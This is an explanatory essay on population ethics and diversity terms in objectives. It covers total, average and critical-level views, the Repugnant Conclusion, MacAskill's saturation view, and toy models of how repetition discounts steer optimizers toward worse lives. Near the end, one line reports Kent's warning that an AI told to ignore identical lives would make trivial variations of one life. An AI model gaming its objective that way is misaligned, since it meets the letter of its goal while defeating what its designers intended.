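# Diversity and novelty terms in objectives and their effects on populations

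## Welfare, populations and objectives

A diversity term is a part of a scoring rule that rewards differences among the things it scores. Philosophers have proposed such terms for theories of what makes a world good, and computer scientists build them into search algorithms and the training of AI models. These terms are usually meant to keep a search for the highest score from endlessly copying one good thing. However, the search may then favor rarer or newer things that are worse in themselves.

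A hypothetical planner with fixed resources can create one of two populations, each of a million people. In the first, everyone lives the best life the resources allow, and the lives are identical in every thought. In the second, no two people are much alike, and every life is slightly less good. If the best life scores 100, these lives score between 95 and 99, with an average of 97. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a choice with the same structure between two worlds named Homogeneity and Variety.

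What the planner should do depends on the planner's objective, a rule that gives every outcome a score. An optimizer is anything that searches for the outcome with the highest score, whether or not it has a mind or intentions. Examples include the planner, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and mutates its best designs, and a training procedure that adjusts a language model so that its outputs earn more reward.

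When the outcomes are whole populations, the objective usually comes from a population axiology. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, defines this as an ordering of states of affairs from better to worse, where the states may differ in how many people ever live. An axiology does not by itself determine what anyone is obliged to do, but an optimizer can use it as an objective once it assigns a number to each outcome.

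### Welfare levels and the zero point

A welfare level is a number for how good a life is for the person who lives it, though some theories assign welfare levels to single experiences instead. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is worse than nothing for the person who lives it. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) set zero at the level of a life as good as one with no experiences. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) point out in *Population Ethics* that such a neutral life may contain nothing good or bad, or equal amounts of both.

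A life barely worth living has welfare just above zero. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit (2004) pictured people who never suffer but have nothing good in their lives except muzak and potatoes. A life can also be just above zero because its ecstasies narrowly outweigh its agonies. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) called these two kinds of life "drab" and "roller-coaster". By then he thought the muzak picture was too simple, because some people like us, left with so little, would compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, while others would find such a life worse than nothing. He therefore asked readers to imagine beings with much simpler minds.

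### Total, average and critical-level views

Let N be the number of people who ever live and Q their average welfare level. Three axiologies then have short formulas:

- Total view: value = N × Q, which is the sum of everyone's welfare.
- Average view: value = Q.
- Critical-level view: value = N × (Q − α), where α is a fixed number, normally positive. Each life adds its welfare level minus α.

Blackorby and colleagues apply these to Parfit's example of a family. A parent has a disabled child whose welfare level will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on that child, the parent's level is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that one, the parent's level is 6, the disabled child's is 0 and the second child's is 6.

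| View | One child (6, 5) | Two children (6, 0, 6) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 11 | 12 | Two children |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 | One child |
| Critical level, α = 2 | 7 | 6 | One child |

The total view is the critical-level view with α set to zero. As α increases, the ranking of the two outcomes changes at α = 1, where both score 9.

The total view also depends heavily on where zero lies. Suppose the scale had placed it two points too low, so that the true levels were 4 and 3 in one outcome and 4, −2 and 4 in the other. The totals would become 7 and 6, and the total view would now favour one child. The averages would each fall by two points and keep their order. A critical level of 2 gives the same totals as this correction, but it implies that a life at level 1 makes the world worse even though it is still good for the person who lives it.

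The average view also has the odd implication that a parent's better choice can depend on the welfare of someone the choice doesn't affect. Blackorby and colleagues show this by adding the long-dead Euclid to both outcomes. If Euclid's welfare level was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are one third and one half, so having two is better. The total and critical-level views give the same ranking whatever Euclid's welfare was, because each life adds a fixed amount regardless of who else exists.

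Both alternatives to the total view, the average view and the critical-level view, lead to the Sadistic Conclusion that adding people with lives worse than nothing is sometimes better than adding people with lives worth living. If ten people are at level 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75, so adding the one person at −10 is better on the average view. With a critical level of 30, one person at −30 contributes −60 and four people at 10 contribute −80, so adding the one person at −30 is better on the critical-level view.

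In the planner's choice, the copies score higher on all three formulas: 100 million against 97 million on the total view, 100 against 97 on the average view, and 90 million against 87 million with a critical level of 10. Forethought argues that the copies also come out ahead on nearly every established theory.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view concerns population size and would arise even if no two lives were alike. If value is the sum of welfare, then for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better, because adding lives can make up for any fall in their quality. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and compared the larger population to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk, but together might hold the greatest mass of milk.

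The table below uses the populations in Pomona College's *Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), a course handout, with welfare levels multiplied by 100. The last column adds a critical level of 10.

| World | People and welfare levels | Total | Average | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,000 |
| A+ | 100 at 100, 100 at 40 | 14,000 | 70 | 12,000 |
| B | 200 at 80 | 16,000 | 80 | 14,000 |
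| Z | 50,000 at 0.33 | 16,500 | 0.33 | −483,500 |

On the total view, Z is the best of the four. The average view ranks it last, and so does the critical-level view, on which every person in Z counts as a loss. But Greaves shows that the critical-level view still implies a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the vast population lives just above α. With α at 10, each life at level 11 adds one point, so 9,001 such lives outrank world A. How troubling this is depends on how good a life at level 11 is. Raising α would ensure that lives just above it are good, but it would also make the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

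Parfit granted that nobody could face the choice between A and Z in practice, because real resources are too limited to produce the largest sum of happiness in the form of Z. He held that the choice is still a fair test of a principle, because we can imagine a life of muzak and potatoes, and we can imagine very many such lives.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Rejecting the total view does not solve the problem, because Parfit found an argument that leads towards Z without assuming that value is a sum. The argument uses the worlds A, A+ and B from the table.

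Population A has a hundred people at welfare level 100. A+ has the same hundred people, still at level 100, and another hundred at level 40. Parfit places the two groups on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so neither knows of the other and no injustice causes the gap between them. The extra people have lives well worth living, and their existence harms nobody. It is hard to believe that their never having lived would have been better. So A+ is not worse than A.

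Suppose circumstances change so that everyone in A+ has a welfare level of 80. The better-off hundred lose 20 points each and the worse-off hundred gain 40. Total welfare rises from 14,000 to 16,000, the average rises from 70 to 80, and the inequality disappears. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement would have to care more about a loss to the best-off than about a larger gain to the same number of worse-off people. Parfit calls the result Divided B. It becomes B when someone crosses the ocean, and the crossing alone makes it neither better nor worse. So B is better than A+.

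If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. Yet most people who compare A and B directly judge B to be worse, as it has twice as many people but all of them are less well off. The Mere Addition Paradox is that these three judgements contradict one another.

The same two moves apply to B. The first adds 200 people at level 30, and the second brings all 400 to level 60, which raises both the total and the average. Repeating the moves enough times leads to a world like Z, with an even larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

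This version has a gap, because someone might hold that A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor exactly as good, and then B could be better than A+ without being better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by making the addition benefit everyone in A, and reaches Z in two steps. World A has one million people at level 100. In A+ the same million are at 101, and 99 million more people live at level 1. In Z all 100 million are at level 3. A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ because the total rises from 200 million to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and everyone is equally well off. Since Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z is better than A if "better than" is transitive.

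Any theory that ranks A above Z has to reject a step in this argument. The average view rejects the addition step, which lowers average welfare from 100 to 2 in Huemer's example. A critical-level view accepts adding people whose welfare is above α, but rejects adding people below α if their combined shortfall outweighs the gains to the people already there. Huemer accepts the conclusion because he thinks each premise is more secure than the intuition against Z. Chappell and colleagues report that a growing number of ethicists also accept it, partly because impossibility theorems prove that no axiology can satisfy every principle of population ethics that seems obvious. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not only for utilitarianism.

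### Pareto and Anonymity

Two further principles say how welfare levels bear on value when the number of people stays the same.

Under the Pareto principle, if the same people exist in two outcomes, and nobody is worse off and somebody is better off in the first, then the first is better. For example, moving a family from welfare levels of 6, 5 and 4 to 6, 5 and 5 is an improvement. The principle does not apply to A and A+, which do not contain the same people.

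Anonymity states that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of lives at each welfare level. Its most familiar use is to rule out favouritism. If Ana has a level of 9 and Ben a level of 4, swapping the two levels makes the world neither better nor worse. Anonymity also implies that a world with a sailor and a mathematician, each at level 80, is exactly as good as a world with two identical sailors at level 80. The total, average and critical-level views all satisfy both principles, because their formulas depend only on how many people there are and how well off they are.

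### Types, discounts and bonuses

An objective needs some notion of type to give weight to the difference between a sailor and a mathematician. A type is a qualitative kind of life, experience or output, and it can have many instances, as one poem can have a thousand printed copies. In Forethought's account, the welfare level is not part of the type, so two instances of the same type of experience can differ in how good they are. Anyone defining such an objective has to decide where one type ends and the next begins, which is hard.

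A repetition discount makes each further instance of a type add less value than the one before. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill describes his theory as roughly the view that the value of a life or experience depends on both its welfare and how many relevantly similar ones already exist. A novelty bonus is extra value an item gets for being new or different, whatever its quality. A diversity term is any rule that scores a set higher because its members differ, including repetition discounts and novelty bonuses. A monoculture is an outcome made up almost entirely of copies of one type.

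A repetition discount or a novelty bonus can reverse the planner's ranking. Suppose a discount lowers the average credit for each of the million copies from 100 to 90. The copies then score 90 million, while the different lives still score 97 million because none is similar enough to another to lose credit. Or suppose the objective has no discount but adds 5 points for each life of a type not yet present. The different lives then score 102 million, while the copies score 100 million and 5 points because only the first copy earns the bonus. A new type of life at welfare level 3 would earn the same 5 points.

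## Why repetition might count for less

### Variety and Homogeneity

Forethought describes two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, every life is very good, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. People differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests, talents and achievements, and near-duplicates are very rare. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. MacAskill finds it intuitive that Variety is better. His general claim, which he calls the Value of Variety, is that if two worlds are equally large and otherwise alike, it is better for people to live many different excellent lives than for everyone to live the same one.

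Pareto and Anonymity together imply the opposite. The proof uses a third world, here called Raised Variety, and three people are enough to illustrate it.

| World | Lives and welfare levels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Sailor 97, mathematician 98, gardener 99 | 294 |
| Raised Variety | Sailor 99, mathematician 99, gardener 99 | 297 |
| Homogeneity | Gardener 99, gardener 99, gardener 99 | 297 |

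1. Raised Variety contains the same three people as Variety, living the same kinds of life. The sailor and the mathematician are better off and the gardener is no worse off. By Pareto, Raised Variety is better than Variety.
2. Raised Variety and Homogeneity both contain three lives at level 99. By Anonymity, they are equally good.

So Homogeneity is better than Variety. The proof works even if the available resources couldn't produce Raised Variety, because it only uses Raised Variety as a comparison. Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up one of the principles. Anonymity is the obvious candidate, because a person who values variety will think Raised Variety is better than Homogeneity even though their welfare levels match.

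The same problem affects every theory on which welfare levels are the only information that matters, a position called formal welfarism. Such a theory reduces the two worlds to lists of numbers, 97, 98 and 99 against 99, 99 and 99, and ignores the fact that one world has a sailor in it. The second list has the higher total, the higher average and less inequality. MacAskill notes that a formally welfarist theory could at most treat the two worlds as incomparable.

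On the total view, the best use of fixed resources is therefore to find the kind of life that yields the most welfare per unit of resource and make as many copies of it as possible. If two kinds tie, a mixture is just as good but no better. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem. Past societies that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off, so nobody has yet had to choose between diversity and greater total welfare. MacAskill thinks digital minds could change that, because their makers could search for the most efficient design and then rerun it perfectly any number of times.

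He does not conclude that something other than welfare must matter. The value of a world could still depend only on facts about the beings who have welfare, as long as those facts include what their lives are like as well as how good those lives are.

One reader who replied to Forethought thought the problem lay in the theory of welfare instead. If friendship is part of a good life, and friendship with one's own clone is worth less than friendship with somebody different, then a world of clones is worse for the clones. The best thing to copy might then be a community or a whole improved Earth. The reader found a universe of identical Earths much less objectionable than a universe of identical people. Copying at that scale makes the monoculture less bleak, but under the total view it would still be better to copy the best Earth than to make a different and slightly worse one.

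### Lost moments and first instances

In his most direct argument for variety, MacAskill imagines a wonderful moment, perhaps of falling in love or of creative insight, that is better than anything humanity has yet experienced. The same resources could produce another moment that is very slightly better, so the imagined world repeats that second moment almost endlessly and nobody ever has the first. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. The idea that a good world contains many kinds of good thing is old and is known as the principle of plenitude.

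Including the missing moment would lose almost nothing, since it would replace one repetition of a moment that is barely better. The example therefore supports giving some extra credit to the first instance of a type, but gives much less support to replacing half of the repetitions with noticeably worse moments.

A commenter on Forethought's summary of the theory applied the same argument to torture. The commenter would choose one torture forever over the same torture alternating with a slightly worse one, and saw no loss in the lack of variety. The commenter suspected that people like variety in these thought experiments because they have so often enjoyed it in life.

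Another argument draws on art and achievement. In MacAskill's examples, the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* had more value than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Replicas still have value, but each additional one adds less. If this is true of art and achievements, it might also be true of lives and experiences. Someone who thinks only welfare matters could also appeal to variety, and say the original *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

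These examples involve more than novelty. The first expedition to the Pole had to cross unknown ground, while the thousandth could follow a known route. A billion copies of the *Mona Lisa* would each be worth very little, but Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* that this may only reflect our habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce. The commenter who raised the torture case gave an example that avoids both problems. A polar bear walks a route that no polar bear has walked before, and the walk is the same as any other in every way that affects welfare. The commenter saw no value in its being the first.

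The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel nevertheless believes that diversity is good in itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) asks what we should hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that will never affect us. He expects most readers to prefer life to sterile rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes alone, and beings who make art and jokes to a planet without them. He also expects readers to hope that those beings differ in their values and ideas. He admits that he has not argued for this view, only described it vividly in the hope that readers already agree.

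The planet is too far away for its diversity to benefit us, but its inhabitants could still benefit, since they might be happier among people unlike themselves. Schwitzgebel says that this is not his reason, but the example does not specify the inhabitants' welfare, whereas Homogeneity is by definition at least as good for everyone in it.

### Repetition within one life

Many people want variety in their own lives. MacAskill imagines someone who can live for an extraordinarily long time, either having a wide range of wonderful experiences or reliving the best one again and again. He thinks most people would choose the variety, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored.

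In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, the philosopher Ben Bramble (2016) makes the much stronger claim that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing qualitatively new in pleasurableness into a person's life, adds nothing in itself to that person's lifetime well-being. If a pleasure is worth 10 points, a thousand identical instances are worth 10,000 points on a simple sum but 10 points on Bramble's view.

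Bramble uses the claim to defend hedonism, the theory that only pleasures and pains determine how well a life goes. The philosopher Fred Feldman had described Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying crude sexual pleasures. Porky has no friends or interesting knowledge, but also no pain, loneliness or boredom. If pleasures simply add up, a long enough life of this kind is better than any normal human life. Bramble replies that Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, while the pleasures of love, learning and art keep changing. Getting to know one person feels different from getting to know another, and a Chopin nocturne gives a different pleasure from a Beatles song. The philosopher Chris Heathwood objected that Porky could vary his pleasures by moving between farms and adding drugs and equipment. Bramble thinks this would mostly give him new ways of having the same pleasures.

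The view seems to imply that a daily cup of coffee is worthless after the first day. Bramble replies that many pleasures that seem repeated contain something new, such as a deeper appreciation of the coffee or a conversation with a new friend. He adds that truly repeated pleasures can still be useful, because they relax us and keep us going until the next new one. These replies will not satisfy someone who thinks the hundredth identical scent of a gardenia is good for its own sake.

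It may also seem strange that an earlier pleasure could make a present one worthless. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble explains that value depends on whether the life as a whole contained any pleasure of that kind, not on the separate instances. The pleasure therefore doesn't stop being valuable at any particular moment. Similarly, a second copy of a stamp doesn't make a collection more complete, whichever copy came first.

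Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, argue that Bramble faces a dilemma over pain. If repeated pains keep making a life worse while repeated pleasures stop making it better, pleasure and pain differ in a way that is hard to believe, and the theory has implausible implications for how to maximize well-being. If repeated pains also stop counting, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than a life of eternal suffering. For example, two people might each have one hour of the same pleasure and one hour of the same pain, after which one repeats the pleasure forever and the other repeats the pain forever. Both lives contain the same kinds of experience, so they would be equally good. Timmerman and Pereira add that Bramble could avoid the dilemma by counting repetitions, but he would then lose his answer to Porky.

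In his later *Passé Pains*, Bramble accepts that purely repeated pains add no further harm in themselves. He warns that when people imagine endless pain, they tend to include growing despair, which would be a new kind of pain. That may explain some of the resistance to his view. But the two lives above are stipulated to contain no despair, and it is still very hard to believe that neither is better.

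A repetition discount need not go all the way to zero. Schwitzgebel compares several possible values for a universe that begins in a Big Bang, ends in a collapse and then happens again in exactly the same way. If one run is worth *x*, the possibilities are:

- Equal value: two runs are worth *x*, and so are infinitely many.
- Linear value: two runs are worth 2*x*, and infinitely many have infinite value.
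- Diminishing returns: two runs are worth more than *x* but less than 2*x*.
- Loss of value: two runs are worth less than *x*.

Bramble's view of pleasure corresponds to equal value. Schwitzgebel argues against it by imagining a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. It meets the same reeds and the same fish each time and enjoys them as if they were new. If someone stopped the goldfish and explained the situation, it would still want to go around again, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many identical circuits it had already swum. If the analogy holds for universes, equal value and loss of value must both be false. Schwitzgebel grants that the first time may be special, which would make diminishing returns correct.

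Whether endless repetition then has infinite value depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If each run is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2*x*. If every run is worth at least some fixed amount, such as a tenth of *x*, the total grows without limit. It also grows without limit if the second run is worth *x*/2, the third *x*/3 and so on, even though the later runs become almost worthless.

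### From one life to many

MacAskill argues that if variety is desirable within a life, it should be desirable across lives too. But one person repeating an experience differs from two people each having it once, because the second person loses nothing if the first has already had it.

Memory explains part of the difference. Suppose a pill erases each day's memories, so that people never notice when they repeat themselves. Today's ice cream is no less worth having because they have forgotten yesterday's. It seems less clear that they benefit from watching a great film for the first time twice. A composer who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have lost something important. So variety can still seem worth wanting when nobody notices the repetition, at least in creative work.

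However, the composer's case does not carry over easily to separate people. That composer could have written two different songs but wrote only one. If two composers on distant planets each write the same song, neither has wasted effort by repeating earlier work. The universe contains one fewer distinct song than it might have, but neither composer's own output is any smaller. The comparison with a single life was supposed to settle whether that kind of loss matters.

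The same gap appears in a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and rescuing ten different people. A single person might prefer ten different years to eleven repetitions of the same year, even if their memory were erased between repetitions. But each of the eleven people has a whole life to lose, and they could reasonably point out that they outnumber the ten.

In the impartial-observer argument, a person compares outcomes by imagining living every life in each one, one after another, and judging which outcome would be best for them. C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare used versions of this test, and MacAskill used a modified one in his book *What We Owe the Future*. The observer would live the same life billions of times in Homogeneity, but billions of different lives, each nearly as good, in Variety. Most people who want variety for themselves would probably choose Variety.

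The result depends on what the observer wants. If each life adds the same amount to the observer's total wherever it comes in the sequence, the observer prefers the greatest sum of welfare, and the test leads back to the total view. Variety is better only for an observer who already cares about it. People also value some kinds of sameness. Someone married for ten years may prefer another ten with the same person to ten with somebody new, and may want to keep to one religion. By the same reasoning, it would be better if everyone followed one religion. Most people who accept the argument for variety would probably reject that conclusion, so they need a way to decide which preferences carry over from one life to many.

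MacAskill claims only that variety should have at least some weight both within a life and across lives, not that the trade-offs must be the same in both cases. As a reason for treating the cases alike, he points out that many utilitarians think the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. If they are right, perhaps all lives are morally parts of one life, and nobody would want that life to consist of one blissful moment repeated forever.

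But removing the boundaries can lead to either of two positions, as MacAskill himself explains using a distinction from the philosopher John Broome. A "uniting" approach treats everyone as parts of one collective person, so what happens in one life can affect the value of another. A "disuniting" approach also breaks up the individual life, so each moment has its own value regardless of what came before. The disuniting approach leads naturally to the total view, on which variety adds no value even within a life. The argument therefore works only for someone with a separate reason to prefer uniting.

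### Usefulness, hedging and boredom

Critics can also accept that most people prefer Variety but deny that the preference reveals anything about value, since variety is plainly useful. Schwitzgebel summarizes a draft by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that a society benefits when its members care about different things. Some cure diseases, others protest against injustice, and a few develop unusual moral ideas that later turn out to be right, as the first abolitionists did. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes MacAskill's theory on the similar ground that variety creates value because people discover what is worth caring about by living different lives.

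Variety can also be a hedge against moral uncertainty. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only lives of type A have value and a 40% chance that only lives of type B do, and that the valuable type is worth 100 points per life. A planner who makes only type A has a 60% chance of creating something valuable, while one who makes equal numbers of both is certain to. But the mixture lowers the expected value per life from 60 points to 50, so only a planner willing to give up some expected value for safety would prefer it. A planner who knew the value of each type would not need to hedge.

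MacAskill accepts that variety is useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him even after allowing for both. The thought experiment fixes the welfare levels, so nobody in Homogeneity lacks any benefit that variety would have brought.

Several commenters on Forethought's summary doubt that people can really imagine a world of identical lives. When we try, we picture ourselves being bored there. But a welfare level of 99 already accounts for any boredom, so marking the world down for it counts the same loss twice. Even asking people to imagine an experience that never becomes boring may not help, since nobody has had one. This objection also applies to the choice within a single life, and MacAskill can't rule it out, because his evidence is the same intuition that is in doubt.

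Some people do not have the intuition and think Homogeneity is the best possible future. In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill concedes that his theory probably won't persuade them much. He asks them to consider the choice within a life, and the other problems of the total view, such as the Repugnant Conclusion, which he thinks a theory of variety can help solve. One commenter noted that the second point is a reason to adopt his particular theory rather than evidence that variety is valuable.

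### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. That person could be told that the universe is now more varied, but the added variety benefits nobody.

If the same people exist in both worlds, this objection relies only on Pareto. Suppose Ana is a gardener at level 99 in Homogeneity and a sailor at level 97 in Variety, and nobody else is better off in Variety. Pareto then ranks Homogeneity higher. If the two worlds contain different people, the move to Variety harms nobody, so Pareto does not apply directly. The case for Homogeneity then also requires Anonymity, as in the original proof.

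MacAskill replies that the Value of Variety is a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is better for each person. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for someone's welfare, so people who believe in such value cannot rely on it to argue against variety. People who think that only welfare matters have no reason to be persuaded by this argument.

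His other reply returns to the analogy with a single life. A person who chooses many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments worse. At one of those moments, the person could complain about not getting the best experience, but that would miss the point, because the life as a whole is richer. In that case, though, the person who has the worse moments also has the richer life. Ana gets the worse life in Variety, and there is no larger person who enjoys the result unless MacAskill's "uniting" approach is right.

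*The Reified Referent*, an essay that develops Thornley's objection, describes two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second gets a wonderful meal. In the other, each gets the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world. The essay concludes that only an imaginary spectator looking into both rooms could find the first world better.

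The essay also raises a difficulty for its own argument, which is that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. Similarly, if two people in sealed rooms have welfare levels of 2 and 10, neither feels the inequality that would disappear if both were at 6. The essay answers that a sum counts only what people feel, whereas a repetition discount gives someone's joy less weight because of a relation that nobody feels. That difference is real, but this complaint is narrower than the claim that nobody benefits. This complaint also counts against the average view, on which Euclid's welfare can change whether a parent should have another child.

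If variety matters in itself, it may not matter much. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) used three thought experiments to examine their own intuitions, and concluded that many types of diversity have intrinsic value but that it may be weak compared with other values. They discuss Mathieu Bouville's observation that imprisoning more women would make prisons more diverse. They agree that other considerations can outweigh diversity in such a case, but point out that a value can be outweighed and still be real. In the three-person example, Variety is better than Homogeneity if its diversity is worth more than 3 points, which it might be even if the value of diversity is weak. Diversity would have to be worth far more to justify replacing one of the three gardeners at level 99 with a new kind of life at level 3.

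## How a repetition discount leads an optimizer to worse lives

The value of adding another gardener depends on how many already exist. Suppose each further gardener counts for half as much as the one before. The first adds 99 points, the sixth adds about 3.1 and the seventh about 1.5. If there were already six gardeners, a planner with room for one more person would choose the new kind of life at level 3 over a seventh gardener at level 99.

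Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, defends a theory of this general kind and accepts that, if variety does more than break ties, anyone who values it must sometimes trade quality of life for more variety.

The discount can be partial or total. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines computer emulations of people running in complete isolation, and compares running one person's life many times with running equally good lives of many different people. Kent calls the intuition that repeated runs are worth less "replication inferiority", and the stronger intuition that runs after the first add nothing "replication futility". Kent finds replication inferiority hard to escape, although nobody in the thought experiment could tire of the repetition.

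### A model with ten types

This model illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. There are ten types of life, one at each welfare level from 1 to 10, and every life requires the same resources. The first life of a type earns credit equal to its welfare. Each further copy earns half as much credit as the one before, although it is just as good for the person who lives it. The optimizer adds lives one at a time, always choosing the one that earns the most credit.

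| Lives | Welfare levels, in the order added | Credit earned | Average welfare so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (new) | 10 | 10 |
| 2–5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 (all new) | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 10, 5 (new), 9, 8, 4 (new) | 5, 5, 4.5, 4, 4 | 7.6 |
| 11–20 | 7, 6, 3 (new), 10, 5, 9, 8, 4, 2 (new), 7 | 3.5, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2.25, 2, 2, 2, 1.75 | 6.85 |
| 21–29 | 6, 3, 10, 5, 9, 8, 4, 2, 1 (new) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.25, 1.25, 1.125, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.38 |

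When two lives earn the same credit, their order is arbitrary. The average does not fall at every step. For example, if the sixth life is the second copy of the best type, the average rises from 8 to 8.33.

The optimizer chooses a life at level 5 only when a second life at level 10 also earns 5, so it has no preference for low welfare itself. In general, a new type enters once its welfare exceeds the discounted value of the next copy of every type already in use. This means *w* > *v* × *d*(*n*) for every type in use, where *w* is the new type's welfare, *v* is the welfare of a type with *n* existing copies, and *d*(*n*) is the fraction of credit the next copy keeps. In this model, *d*(*n*) = (1/2)^*n*.

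From the twentieth life onwards, every run of ten lives contains one of each type. The best type's early lead in numbers therefore stops growing and affects the average less as the population increases. The average is 5.77 after a hundred lives and tends towards 5.5, the unweighted mean of the ten types.

With room for twenty lives, an optimizer following the total view would make twenty copies of the best type, with a total welfare of 200. The discounted objective credits those copies with 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which adds up to just under 20. The selection that maximizes the discounted objective scores 87, but its total welfare is only 137. The optimizer gives up 63 points of welfare because the discounted objective no longer counts most of them.

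### Discounts and bonuses below zero

Suppose the list of types continues below 1, to 0, −1, −2 and so on. A discount that multiplies welfare by a positive fraction can't make any of the negative types worth adding, however steep it is. The first life at −2 lowers the score by 2, and each later one still lowers it, because a negative number multiplied by a positive fraction is still negative.

Unlike a repetition discount, a novelty bonus adds to welfare instead of multiplying it. If the bonus is 3 points for the first life of each type, repeats count for nothing, and resources are unlimited, the optimizer adds one life of every type with welfare above −3. The result is thirteen lives at levels from 10 down to −2, with an average of 4. The life at −2 is worse than nothing for the person who lives it, but it raises the score by 1.

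The same bonus has a much smaller effect when repeats count in full and resources are limited. Another life at level 10 always adds 10 points, so a new type has to be above level 7 to beat it. The optimizer makes one life each at levels 10, 9 and 8. It is then indifferent between a life at level 7 and another at level 10, and after that it copies the best type until its resources run out. If it breaks the tie by making the copy, the bonus changes only the second and third choices, and twenty lives have an average level of 9.85.

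Combining the two rules removes this protection. If the first life of a type earns its welfare plus 3, and each repeat earns half the welfare credit of the life before, copies of good lives eventually become worth less than the bonus. The optimizer creates a life with welfare −1 by its twenty-second choice and one with welfare −2 by its thirty-second. Under the discount alone, it would create neither, however many lives it made.

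If only the rarity of experiences matters, a world where someone suffers in an unusual enough way could rank above one where the same person has a good but common life. Livermore rejects this and suggests counting diversity only among positive experiences. That rule would withhold the bonus from a life at −2, but it could still rank an unusual life at level 4 above a common one at level 6.

Including the welfare level in the definition of a type can create another incentive to make worse lives, since a life could then count as new simply because nobody had yet lived at such a low level. *The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety could in this way encourage a wider spread of good and bad experiences, including more severe suffering. Forethought avoids the direct incentive by leaving welfare out of the type.

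### The steepness of the discount

The average falls more slowly under a gentler discount. If each copy in the ten-type model keeps 90% of the credit of the one before, the average is 9 after ten lives and 8.5 after twenty, and the optimizer does not choose the type at level 1 until the 149th life. Under Kent's replication futility, the optimizer uses all ten types in its first ten choices, so the average is 5.5 after ten lives, and further lives add no credit.

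Where the average ends up depends on how the discount behaves over many copies:

- If each copy keeps a fixed fraction of the previous copy's credit, whether 50% or 90%, the average tends to 5.5.
- If the second copy is worth half its welfare, the third a third and so on, better types keep a lasting advantage in numbers. There are eventually about ten lives at level 10 for every life at level 1, and the average tends to 7.
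- If no copy is ever worth less than 60% of its welfare, another life at level 10 always earns at least 6. Types below 6 never enter, and the average eventually climbs back towards 10.

MacAskill prefers a discount that is barely noticeable until very similar lives are extremely numerous, which he calls "soft saturation". In Forethought's example, a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to its maximum value. The value of a world with fewer than trillions of lives would then be almost exactly its total welfare, as on the total view. One of the curves he proposes is still straight to within about one part in 10,000 at the halfway point. On that curve, if types do not overlap and have equal maximum values, an optimizer would start creating lives of a type 90% as good as the best only when the best type had reached about 79% of its maximum value.

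A soft discount would prevent the descent to worse lives in small populations, but monocultures are a concern mainly for civilizations that could make enormous numbers of copies. At that scale, even a soft discount eventually affects which lives the optimizer creates, and a discount too weak to do so could not prevent a monoculture.

### The supply of good types

An optimizer with many excellent types can add variety with little loss of quality. If the model had a thousand types spread evenly between levels 9 and 10, a new type would always be worth more than a second copy, which earns at most 5, so the first thousand lives would all be different and none would be below level 9.

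Small variations might provide such a supply. Kent warns that an AI told to ignore identical lives would probably make slight, easily produced variations on a single life. MacAskill's example is a change in the shade of a background object. Forethought contrasts two rules for valuing such a variation. Under one, only exact copies lose their value, so the altered life adds almost full value and an identical one adds none. Under the other, which is MacAskill's own theory, the copy and the altered life each add slightly less than the original. An optimizer that counts trivial variations as new keeps welfare high but produces a near-monoculture. If it counts them as repeats, it has to look further for new lives, and those may be worse.

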